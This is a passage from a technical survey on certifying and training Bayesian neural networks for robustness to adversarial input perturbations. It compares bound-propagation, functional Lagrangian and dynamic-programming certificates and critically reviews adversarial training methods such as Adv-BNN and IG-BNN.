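Wicker and colleagues reuse the weight boxes from their work on probabilistic robustness. They no longer sort the boxes into safe and unsafe ones, because every network contributes to the average. For each box $J_i$, bound propagation gives a lower limit on the probability of class $c$ over all weights in the box and all inputs in $T$. Weighting these limits by the posterior probability $P(J_i)$ of each box gives

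$$\bar p_c(x')\;\ge\;\sum_i P(J_i)\min_{x\in T,\;w\in J_i}p_c(x,w)$$

where $p_c(x,w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives class $c$. The boxes must not overlap. They also leave part of the posterior uncovered, and the lower bound treats all networks there as giving class $c$ a probability of 0. The upper bound uses the highest value in each box and treats the uncovered networks as giving class $c$ a probability of 1.

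Suppose three boxes hold 50%, 30% and 10% of the posterior, and the correct class has a probability of at least 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in them, respectively. The lower bound on its averaged probability is $0.45+0.24+0.06=0.75$, which is above 0.5, so the decision cannot change. If the highest probabilities in the boxes are 1, 0.95 and 0.9, the upper bound is 0.875 plus 0.1 for the uncovered 10% of the posterior, or 0.975.

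An important weakness of the method is that it looks for the worst input separately in each box. In the example with three samples, it would find a minimum of 0.3 for each sample and report a lower bound of 0.3, although the true minimum of the average is 0.7. The bound therefore leaves out any robustness that comes from samples failing at different inputs, which was one of the main reasons to expect a BNN to be robust. Splitting $T$ into smaller pieces would help, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

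Uncovered posterior probability is a bigger problem in regression. The outputs have no upper or lower limit, so with a Gaussian posterior, any uncovered probability makes the bound infinite.

### Certifying that a BNN stays uncertain

An upper bound on the averaged probabilities can prove that no attacker can make the BNN confident. Wicker and colleagues choose a threshold, such as 0.4, and check that the upper bound for every class stays below it on the whole perturbation set. A detector needs this kind of guarantee against attacks that lower the predictive entropy. With ten classes and no probability above 0.4, the entropy is at least 1.52 bits, out of a maximum of 3.32. The minimum occurs when two classes have probability 0.4 and one has 0.2.

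One experiment tested this on an MNIST network with 1,000 FashionMNIST images. Without an attack, the network never gave any class a probability above about 0.25. The upper bounds on these probabilities stayed below 0.4 up to $\epsilon=0.06$, but at $\epsilon=0.10$ they no longer guaranteed anything.

They also tested a network that distinguishes two traffic signs, with a threshold of 0.55 and $\epsilon=2/255$. They certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. However, this network was only 72% accurate on real signs, and certifying uncertainty is easier when a network is often unsure.

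### Results and a problem with coverage

The table summarises the main tests of decision robustness in the 2023 preprint.

| | Aircraft collision avoidance | MNIST | Two traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 hidden layer, 125 neurons | 1 hidden layer, 128 neurons | 2 convolutional layers, 1 fully connected |
| Weights and biases | 1,255 | 101,770 | 471,000 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0.125 | up to 0.25 | 2/255 (0.008) |
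| Result | bounds 0.08 apart on average (variational), 0.11 (HMC) | average lower bound above 0.5 up to $\epsilon=0.075$ | 53.8% of 250 images certified |
| Time per input | 0.54 s (variational), 0.07 s (HMC) | 24.8 s | 34.2 s |

The collision-avoidance system consists of 40 such networks, which recommend one of five turn advisories. On average, the lower bounds were higher for the HMC networks than for the variational ones, but for a few inputs the HMC networks' upper and lower bounds were as much as 0.72 apart.

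Wicker and colleagues trained the MNIST and traffic-sign networks with a method that promotes robustness. Without it, the traffic-sign network reached 98% accuracy, but they could not certify any image. The MNIST result is an average over 1,000 images, so it does not mean that every image was safe at $\epsilon=0.075$.

The variational results are hard to reconcile with the published settings, as were some of the probabilistic robustness results. The lower bound cannot exceed the share of the posterior that the boxes cover, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds is at least the uncovered share. On MNIST, five boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations in each of 101,770 directions cover less than $10^{-550}$ of an independent Gaussian posterior. Three boxes of three standard deviations cover about as little of the traffic-sign posterior if all its weights are Bayesian. The lower bounds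 should therefore be practically 0 and the upper bounds practically 1, which would rule out the certificates of uncertainty too.

The code may contain the same error that Batten and colleagues found in the 2020 version, or the settings may differ from the description. HMC does not have this problem if the certificate includes every stored sample.

In the 2025 version, Wicker and colleagues tested larger images. They trained a four-layer convolutional BNN to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays and obtained informative lower bounds for images of up to 128 by 128 pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels, they could not certify uncertainty for any unfamiliar image, even though they counted any averaged probability below 0.8 as uncertain. A new network that classified three traffic signs was 96% accurate, but its guarantees held only up to $\epsilon=0.001$, about an eighth of the value in the preprint.

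### Functional Lagrange multipliers

Weight boxes are inefficient because a network has far more weights than neurons. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) instead tracks the random values of the neurons from layer to layer.

Let $z_k$ be the values after layer $k$ in a network with $K$ layers. These values are random even for a fixed input because the weights are random. For a given wrong class, let $c(z_K)$ be the probability of that class minus the probability of the correct class. The decision is safe if the average of $c$ is below zero for every wrong class and every input in $T$.

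One now chooses a function $\lambda_k$ for each layer, called a functional multiplier, then adds and subtracts its average:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(z_K)]=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1(z_1)]+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(z_{k+1})-\lambda_k(z_k)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[c(z_K)-\lambda_K(z_K)\big]$$

All the added terms cancel, so this holds for any choice of functions. Each term now involves at most two neighbouring layers and can be bounded separately, by taking the worst possible value of $z_k$ while still averaging over the random weights that lead from $z_k$ to $z_{k+1}$. The sum of these bounds is an upper bound on the average of $c$, and an optimiser searches for the functions that make it as low as possible.

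For example, suppose a value $z$ always lies between 0 and 2, its average is at most 1 for every input the attacker can choose, and we want to bound the average of $z^2$. Taking the worst case over $z$ gives a bound of 4. With the multiplier $\lambda(z)=2z$, the difference $z^2-2z$ is never positive on this range, so the average of $z^2$ is at most twice the average of $z$, which is at most 2. This is the best possible bound, since a $z$ that is 0 or 2 with equal probability reaches it.

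The ideal multipliers make the bound exact, but finding them is as hard as the original problem. Berrada and colleagues therefore used linear functions, which are easy to handle in the hidden layers. The number of calculations for the last term, which contains the softmax, is proportional to $3^d$ for $d$ classes. This factor is 59,049 for ten classes and about $3\times10^{20}$ for all 43 classes of German traffic signs.

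The method assumes that the weights of different layers are independent and that every layer's output has a finite range. Gaussian weights violate the second assumption, so Berrada and colleagues cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. They compared their method with linear bound propagation on the six MNIST networks from the 2020 experiments, using 500 test images. The table shows the share of images with a certified correct decision.

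| Network | $\epsilon$ | Linear bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1×256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| 1×512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2×256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2×512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 2×1024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

The gains are between 3 and 14 percentage points. Achieving them takes about 520 seconds per network and setting, on top of about 17 seconds for linear bound propagation.

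These certificates apply to the truncated posterior, which, like a weight box of the same width, holds almost none of the original probability. Adams and colleagues therefore call the bounds optimistic. But the certificates would apply to the model in use if a developer deployed the truncated BNN, redrawing any weight that falls outside its limits. In the 1×128 network, this would change about 275 of the 101,770 weights in a typical sample, and the predictions would probably hardly change.

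Berrada and colleagues also certified the detection of unfamiliar images. They measured the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one when an attacker may perturb the unfamiliar image. Random ranking scores 50%. For a small BNN trained on MNIST, with handwritten letters as the unfamiliar images, their method raised the guaranteed score from 55.4% with bound propagation to 65.0% at $\epsilon=0.01$, and from 18.9% to 36.1% at $\epsilon=0.05$.

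For a dropout network with 11.8 million neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the guaranteed score rose from 0% to 29.5% at $\epsilon=0.001$. An actual attack reduced the score to 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. The guarantee therefore does not prove that the detector is better than chance.

### Working backwards through the layers

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, approximate the ideal multipliers directly. They use dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into stages and solves it from the last stage to the first. Here each layer is a stage. Leaving out biases, let $V_K(z)$ be the averaged softmax output when the last hidden layer has the values $z$. For each earlier layer,

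$$V_{k-1}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\big[V_k\big(\phi(W_{k-1}z)\big)\big]$$

where $W_{k-1}$ contains the random weights of one layer and $\phi$ is the activation function. The last function in this recursion, $V_0(x)$, is exactly the averaged prediction for the input $x$. The recursion is valid because the weights of different layers are independent, so one can average over one layer at a time.

Computing $V_k$ exactly is still intractable, so Adams and colleagues enclose it between functions made of linear pieces. Each step uses the fact that a weighted sum of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. If a neuron's input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output after a ReLU is

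$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

with $\Phi$ again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This expression is convex, so a tangent gives a linear lower bound and a plane through points on the edge of the range gives an upper bound.

Averaging first makes a large difference. For a neuron with input 1 and a weight that follows $N(0,1)$, the formula gives an average output of 0.40, while a method that looks for the worst weight within three standard deviations can only bound the output between 0 and 3.

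Gaussian values can be arbitrarily large, and a single linear function would be a very poor bound over an infinite range. Adams and colleagues therefore split the possible values of each hidden layer into a main region, which holds nearly all the probability, and the rest. They can bound the contribution of the rest because the Gaussian density falls much faster than a linear function grows, so the certificate covers the whole posterior. The linear bounds also use the same input for all weights, so when samples fail at different inputs, those that fail at one input can be offset by those that don't.

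The implementation assumes a Gaussian variational posterior with independent layers. For HMC or dropout, the same approach would bound an average of finitely many ordinary networks. More regions per layer make the bounds tighter, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In almost all the tests, two regions per layer were enough.

Adams and colleagues compared the largest $\epsilon$ that each method could certify, averaged over 100 test images. The functional Lagrangian again had an advantage because its posterior was truncated at three standard deviations.

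| Network | MNIST, BNN-DP | MNIST, functional Lagrangian | FashionMNIST, BNN-DP | FashionMNIST, functional Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 0.0080 |
| 1×512 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 | 0.0092 | 0.0048 |
| 2×256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 3×64 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |

BNN-DP roughly doubles the certified $\epsilon$ for most of these networks and covers the whole posterior. It is also about a thousand times faster on FashionMNIST.

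The ranking is different for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, BNN-DP certified an $\epsilon$ of at most 0.00011, compared with 0.00021 for the functional Lagrangian, but it took about 2 seconds instead of 200. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to the truncation, which leaves out more of the posterior as the network grows.

For a regression network with 256 hidden neurons on a robot-arm dataset, the certified range for the average output at $\epsilon=0.01$ was 0.04 wide with BNN-DP and 24.7 wide with the functional Lagrangian. With three layers of 256 neurons, BNN-DP's range was 69 wide even at $\epsilon=0.0005$, which is too wide to be useful, while the functional Lagrangian's was over 20 million wide.

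### Control loops with no time limit

In a control system, each decision affects the situation the system faces next, so certifying single predictions is not enough. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) consider a BNN that chooses the actions and draws new weights at every step. Gaussian weights can take any value, so such a controller usually has a small chance of choosing a dangerous action. If that chance is one in a million per step and the controller acts ten times a second, the probability of at least one dangerous action in a day is 58%.

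Lechner and colleagues therefore restrict the posterior by allowing each weight to vary only within an interval around its mean and redrawing any value that falls outside. They then look for a safe invariant. This is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave with any allowed weights. If such a set exists, the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

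The search uses a second, ordinary neural network to mark the states that belong to the set:

1. Train the network to include the starting states and exclude the unsafe ones.
2. Use a constraint solver to look for a state in the set, and allowed weights, that would take the system out of it. Also check all starting and unsafe states.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and train again. If none exists, the proof is complete.

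After each success, they widen the weight intervals and repeat the search. The table shows the widest intervals they could certify, in standard deviations on either side of the mean.

| Task | First layer fixed | Time | All layers Bayesian | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 760 s | 0.5 | 96 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 40 s | 1.5 | 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 154 s | 1.5 | 225 s |

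Retraining on counterexamples was essential. Without it, the search succeeded in only one of the six cases, with an interval of 0.2 standard deviations.

Narrow intervals remove much of the weight uncertainty that makes the controller Bayesian. Truncating at two standard deviations leaves 88% of each weight's original spread, while truncating at 0.5 leaves only 28%. The proof also requires an exact model of how the system responds to each action, and the three test systems have only two or three state variables. Within those limits, the guarantee is absolute for the restricted controller, and the same weight intervals can keep a system safe while it explores during training.

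### Reaching a goal without entering danger

A BNN can also model an unknown system. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues use a BNN to predict the next state from the current state and action, then feed that prediction back in as the next input. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps without first entering an unsafe region. An earlier version, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), introduced the backward calculation used to compute the bound.

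The calculation divides the states into small cells and starts at the final step, where cells in the goal have the value 1 and all others 0. For a cell one step earlier, the algorithm propagates the whole cell and a weight box through the BNN, adds a margin for noise, and finds every cell the system could reach. It takes the lowest value among those cells. If boxes containing 95% of the posterior lead only to cells with a value of at least 0.8, the new value is $0.95\times0.8=0.76$, before a correction for noise. Repeating this for each earlier step gives a guarantee for every starting cell.

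The noise correction weakens such guarantees as the number of steps grows. The algorithm covers 99% of the noise in each state dimension and counts the rest as failure. With four dimensions, each step multiplies the guarantee by $0.99^4\approx0.96$. A state that needs ten steps to reach the goal cannot get a guarantee above 67%, even with a perfect model.

The guarantee also assumes that the BNN draws new weights at each step, whereas the real system presumably follows the same laws throughout. Suppose 10% of the posterior samples model the system wrongly. If a single wrong step causes a crash, the chance of surviving ten steps is 90% with fixed weights but only 35% with redrawn weights. If a crash instead takes ten wrong steps in a row, its probability is still 10% with fixed weights but almost zero with redrawn weights. A bound for redrawn weights can therefore be too pessimistic or too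 optimistic for a system with fixed but unknown laws.

Wicker and colleagues also choose actions that maximise the guaranteed probability. In their main tests, a moving point had to steer around obstacles, and a BNN with 50 hidden neurons modelled its position and velocity. They tried 100 actions in every cell and kept the one with the highest guaranteed probability. On their hardest benchmark, this gave more than four times as many certifiable states as a policy learned purely from data, and more than three times the average guaranteed probability. Some of this gain may come from choosing actions that are easier to certify rather than safer.

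The method is practical only for systems with few dimensions. With 50 cells per dimension, four dimensions give 6.25 million cells, while ten would give nearly $10^{17}$. For more complicated action spaces, Wicker and colleagues also train neural networks to choose the actions, but they still need the grid of states for the certificate.

### How certified perturbations compare with attacks

For image classifiers, BNN-DP provides the most useful comparison with attacks because its certificates cover the whole Gaussian posterior. The table compares its best average results with the values of $\epsilon$ typical of attacks on BNNs.

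| Dataset | Certified $\epsilon$ | Usual $\epsilon$ in attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0150 | 0.3 | 20 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.0128 | 0.1 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00011 | 0.031 | about 285 |

The certified change on MNIST is almost four grey levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10 it is about a thirty-sixth of one level, so an attacker who edits an ordinary image file could not make a change that small.

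A certified $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on a network's robustness, and a successful attack sets an upper limit. In tests by Feng and colleagues, PGD changed nearly every decision at the usual values of $\epsilon$, so no method could have certified those decisions at those values. It is unclear how much of the gap between the two limits comes from loose bounds, because Feng and colleagues attacked different networks from the ones that were certified. Running PGD with increasing $\epsilon$ on the certified networks would give a tighter upper limit on their robustness.

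## Training Bayesian networks to withstand perturbations

Undefended BNNs fail against a correct attack, so several groups have tried to train robust ones. The standard method for ordinary networks is adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images with PGD and trains the network on the perturbed images. Combining it with Bayesian inference produces more robust BNNs, but it is harder to tell whether the Bayesian part contributes anything, because adversarial training also makes ordinary networks more robust.

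### Where the adversary enters the objective

Variational inference looks for the distribution $q(w)$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big]+\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(x_i,y_i,w)\big]$$

where $\ell=-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$ is the loss of a single network. To make training adversarial, one replaces each $x_i$ with the worst input in its perturbation set. The maximum can go outside the average over the weights, so that one perturbation has to work against the whole posterior. It can also go inside, so that every network faces a perturbation made for it alone. A deployed BNN faces neither, because a real attacker targets the loss of the averaged prediction. The three quantities have a fixed order:

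$$\max_{x'}\big(-\log\mathbb{E}_q[p(y\mid x',w)]\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(x',y,w)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_{x'}\ell(x',y,w)\big]$$

Suppose the attacker can choose between two perturbations, and the posterior consists of two equally probable networks. The first perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.2 in one network and leaves it at 0.9 in the other, and the second does the reverse. Under either perturbation, the averaged prediction is 0.55, which gives a loss of 0.60, while the average of the two networks' losses is 0.86. The average of each network's worst loss is 1.61. Training on either of the two larger losses also pushes down the smallest. However, training on the average of the worst losses does not reward networks for being vulnerable to different perturbations.

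### Adv-BNN and the attack that drew too few weights

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, put the maximum outside the average. Their posterior has an independent Gaussian for each weight, and they minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{x'_i}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell(x'_i,y_i,w)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big]$$

The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, weakens the KL term. That term is the main thing keeping the weights spread out, so as $\alpha$ approaches zero the method turns into something close to ordinary adversarial training. Each training step has three parts:

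1. Attack the batch with PGD, drawing new weights at every PGD step.
2. Draw another set of weights and compute the loss on the attacked images.
3. Add the KL term and update the mean and spread of every weight.

The tests used CIFAR-10, STL-10 (photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, with only 5,000 for training) and ImageNet-143 (a subset of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels). Without adversarial training, a BNN was no more robust than an ordinary network, but an adversarially trained BNN appeared much more robust than an adversarially trained ordinary network.

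| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Ordinary network, adversarially trained | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |

The attack behind these figures also drew only one set of weights per step. Liu and colleagues argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, and they found that even 1,000 steps hardly changed the result. But PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient, which discards much of the information in a noisy one. If a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across the posterior, a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, compared with 74% for the average of 40 draws.

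In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) repeated the STL-10 test with an attack that averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. He also tuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network and trained a new Adv-BNN on this attack.

| Network | Clean | $\epsilon=0.035$ | $\epsilon=0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from Liu and colleagues | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary, tuned by Zimmermann | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
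| Adv-BNN, averaged attack | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Adv-BNN's original advantage at $\epsilon=0.035$ was about ten percentage points. The best Adv-BNN leads the tuned network by 0.6 points at that $\epsilon$, which is within the sampling error for 8,000 test images, and by 2.6 points at $\epsilon=0.07$. Zimmermann points out that a gap this small could come from the choice of training settings.

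The original Adv-BNN's clean accuracy is six points higher than the tuned ordinary network's. But the two ordinary networks show that one can trade clean accuracy for robustness without any Bayesian method, and the Adv-BNN lies less than two points above a straight line between them. Averaging the gradients is also the weaker form of attack, since it follows the expected gradient and not the loss of the averaged prediction. The remaining advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

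On CIFAR-10, another group's averaged attack lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy at $\epsilon=0.035$ from 45.4% to 37.7%. Adv-BNN was still 6.6 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network, though nobody retuned the ordinary network in this case. At $\epsilon=0.07$, Adv-BNN was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network.

### Particles and information gain

The CIFAR-10 re-test comes from Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense*. They suspected that a Gaussian posterior with a single peak yields networks that are too similar. Their method, IG-BNN, represents the posterior by ten complete networks, called particles, and trains them together with Stein variational gradient descent. Each particle moves by

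$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j}\mathcal{L}-\frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the kernel $k$ is close to 1 for nearby particles and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ using gradients shared among nearby particles. The second term pushes particles apart, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of this repulsion.

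The loss has a second new element. Information gain is the mutual information between label and weights, the measure of epistemic uncertainty introduced earlier. Doan and colleagues reason that a robust model should learn as much from an attacked image as from the original, so they penalise any difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\ell(x',y,w)\big]+\lambda\,\big|I(x)-I(x')\big|$$

The method needs the repulsion between particles because ten identical particles would make both information gains zero and trivially satisfy the penalty. The training perturbations reached 8/255 (about 0.031). The test attack took 20 steps and averaged the gradients of the ten particles.

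| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 0.035 | STL-10, clean | STL-10, 0.035 | STL-10, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 80.3% | 31.1% | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 37.7% | 59.9% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| Particles only | – | – | 63.6% | 36.6% | 19.4% |
| Particles with information gain | 83.6% | 50.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 27.3% |

On STL-10 at $\epsilon=0.035$, replacing the Gaussian posterior with particles adds 5.2 points and the information-gain penalty adds another 11.6. These gains are large, but there are several reasons for caution.

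The figures for the ordinary network are identical to those in the Adv-BNN paper, so the comparison does not use Zimmermann's stronger baseline. The comparison is also between ten networks and one. It does not include an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, each adversarially trained, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging more networks.

The choice of attack matters even more for IG-BNN than for Adv-BNN, because IG-BNN trains posterior samples to disagree, and the expected gradient is least reliable when they do. In one test at $\epsilon=0.015$, perturbed images fooled one particle every time, but most of the other particles still classified them correctly.

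Doan and colleagues checked for masked gradients by running Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=0.035$ was 78.9% under this attack, well above the 50.2% under PGD. This does not rule out masked gradients, because Square Attack may be weak against this model.

The proof that the title also mentions is of a theorem that bounds the gap between the error on clean images and the error on attacked ones, using the information-gain difference. However, the inequality already holds with $\lambda=0$, and adding the difference only makes the bound looser. An appendix derives a tighter version, but one step reverses an inequality, and the result is false. For example, if a single network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 on clean images and 0.4 on attacked ones, the gap is 0.1, but the formula limits it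 to 0.02. The case for the information-gain penalty therefore rests on the STL-10 experiment.

### Worst-case bounds in the likelihood

PGD may miss the worst input during training as well as in a test. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this by putting a worst-case bound into the likelihood. Their robust likelihood mixes a network's ordinary prediction with its lowest one in the perturbation set:

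$$p_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x,w)=\lambda\,p(y\mid x,w)+(1-\lambda)\min_{x'\in T}p(y\mid x',w)$$

In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.25. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so training uses a lower bound from interval propagation, which is differentiable with respect to the weights. Since the weights are fixed for each draw, only the input is an interval, and the bounds are tighter than those for boxes of weights.

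Replacing the standard likelihood with the robust one can shift the posterior drastically. Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on clean images, but an attacker can reduce it to 0.05. For network B, the probability is 0.90 on clean images and 0.80 under attack. The standard likelihood favours A by a factor of 1.1 per image, or about 14,000 over 100 images. The robust likelihood per image is 0.285 for A and 0.825 for B, which favours B by a factor of about $10^{46}$ over 100 images.

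The method works with any form of inference that uses a likelihood. In variational inference, each step draws a batch and a set of weights, computes the clean prediction and the worst-case bound, and uses a mixture of the two in the loss. In HMC, the same mixture changes the potential energy that determines how the particle moves. Wicker and colleagues also tested SWAG, Bayes by Backprop, NoisyAdam and VOGN.

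On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, no images could be certified for networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and standard training. Training on PGD examples gave around 80% accuracy under PGD, but still no certificates. Training with the interval bound gave similar accuracy under PGD and certificates for up to 75% of test images. The best certified accuracy was 73% on FashionMNIST at the same $\epsilon$ and 50% on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=1/255$. Tighter linear bounds confirmed that the certified radius was about twice as large with interval-bound training as with standard training.

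Feng and colleagues found errors in this paper's attack code, so the accuracies it reports under PGD are probably too high. The errors do not affect the certificates, which involve no attack. The certificates cover the average of a stored set of networks and use only interval bounds for each network, so they do not depend on boxes of weights that contain almost none of the posterior. If the BNN draws new weights for each prediction, the guarantee becomes statistical.

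The study has no adversarially trained ordinary network as a control. Wicker and colleagues call their CIFAR-10 result comparable to the state of the art for ordinary networks, but they take the figure for those networks from another paper. The experiments show that interval bounds make BNNs certifiable, but not whether a BNN trained this way is more robust than a single network trained with the same bounds.

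### Whether the result is still a posterior

Feng and colleagues object that all three methods no longer perform Bayesian inference. Variational inference approximates the posterior for a given model and dataset. Once the adversary changes the data or the loss, the solution no longer approximates that posterior, even if the formulas look the same.

A related problem is that the robust likelihood's values for the different classes don't add up to 1, although Wicker and colleagues describe it as a well-defined probability. If there are only two classes and an attacker can move the probability of each anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the minimum for each is 0.3, so with $\lambda=0$ the two likelihoods add up to 0.6. One could assign the missing 0.4 to an extra outcome in which the attacker succeeds, but that is a different model from the one Wicker and colleagues state.

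Generalised Bayesian inference can replace the negative log-likelihood with any suitable loss and still yield a proper distribution over the weights. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses this approach to define an adversarially robust posterior from a worst-case loss, then applies PAC-Bayesian theory to bound how well the resulting predictor will do on new data.

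For linear regression, one can write the worst case out. With a perturbation of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$, the largest squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|\big)^2$$

This formula also shows how robust training differs from the averaging that was supposed to protect BNNs. In the earlier two-feature example, the second feature was always zero in training, so its weight $w_2$ kept its prior $N(0,1)$ and the defence relied on positive and negative slopes cancelling. With robust training, the loss depends on $w_2$ through $\|w\|$. If the noise variance is 1, $\epsilon=0.1$ and residuals are negligible, 100 training examples halve the posterior variance of $w_2$, and 10,000 reduce it to about 0.01. Averaging then has little left to cancel, because each sampled network becomes robust by itself.

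The earlier *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018) also gives the attacker a distribution. Its algorithm alternates between drawing adversarial data given the current weights and drawing weights given the current data. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both of these conditional distributions, so the algorithm does not sample from a posterior, though it may still be useful in practice. Intuitively, the two conditionals conflict because the attacker's gives more probability to pairs of data and weights with a high loss, while the learner's gives more to pairs with a low loss.

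### The attacker as a random channel

In October 2025, Arce and colleagues proposed a framework that treats the attacker as a noisy channel. The channel turns a clean input $x$ into an altered input $x'$ with probability $p(x'\mid x,w)$, which represents the defender's beliefs about the attacker. The channel can depend on the weights $w$ because an attacker may know the model.

In the proactive defence, the defender trains as if each label came from an altered version of its input. The likelihood averages over the possible attacks:

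$$p(y\mid x,w)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x,w)}\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big]$$

These values add up to 1 over the classes. Training maximises a lower bound on the variational objective, which requires only drawing weights, drawing from the channel and taking a gradient step. If the channel always returns the worst input and the posterior shrinks to a single network, the method becomes standard adversarial training. Prediction takes no longer than for any other BNN.

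The reactive defence leaves training alone and tries to infer the clean input at prediction time. Given an altered input $x'$, it asks which training inputs $x_i$ could have produced it, and averages the predictions for those:

$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,w_s),\qquad \omega_{si}\propto p(x'\mid x_i,w_s)$$

For each posterior sample $s$, the weights $\omega_{si}$ add up to 1. With a Gaussian channel they depend only on the distance between $x'$ and $x_i$, so the defence resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier. The network never processes the altered input. An online version also gives more influence to posterior samples that explain $x'$ well. Both versions need the whole training set at prediction time and a formula for the channel's probability, which most iterative attacks lack.

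Arce and colleagues tested all of this with variational BNNs. The MNIST results below are for perturbations of Euclidean length 2, which is 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. Training for each trained defence in the table used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, except for the mixture of attacks, where the paper does not give the split.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, then entropy | Entropy only |
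|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% | 89% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% | 79% |
| One-step attack with added noise | 96% | 67% | 84% | 93% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% | 94% |
| Attacks from a learned network | 96% | 60% | 83% | 93% |
| Reactive, online | 89% | 81% | 84% | 88% |

The entropy attack is designed to raise the predictive entropy. The combined attack is a version of PGD+ whose second half is also designed to raise entropy, whereas the original PGD+ lowers it to hide an error. Raising entropy tends to move an image back towards a decision boundary, which would explain why the undefended network classifies 53% of images correctly under the combined attack and only 6% under PGD.

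The most striking comparison is between standard adversarial training, which got 14% right under PGD, and training on the one-step attack with added noise, which got 67%. Both use one-step attacks, and Arce and colleagues attribute the difference to the random channel. However, the baseline seems to have trained badly. It got only 44% right under a one-step attack, the kind it had trained on. Its average negative log-likelihood on clean images was 2.82, worse than the 2.30 it would get by assigning 10% probability to every digit. The tests don't include adversarial training with many PGD steps, the usual standard.

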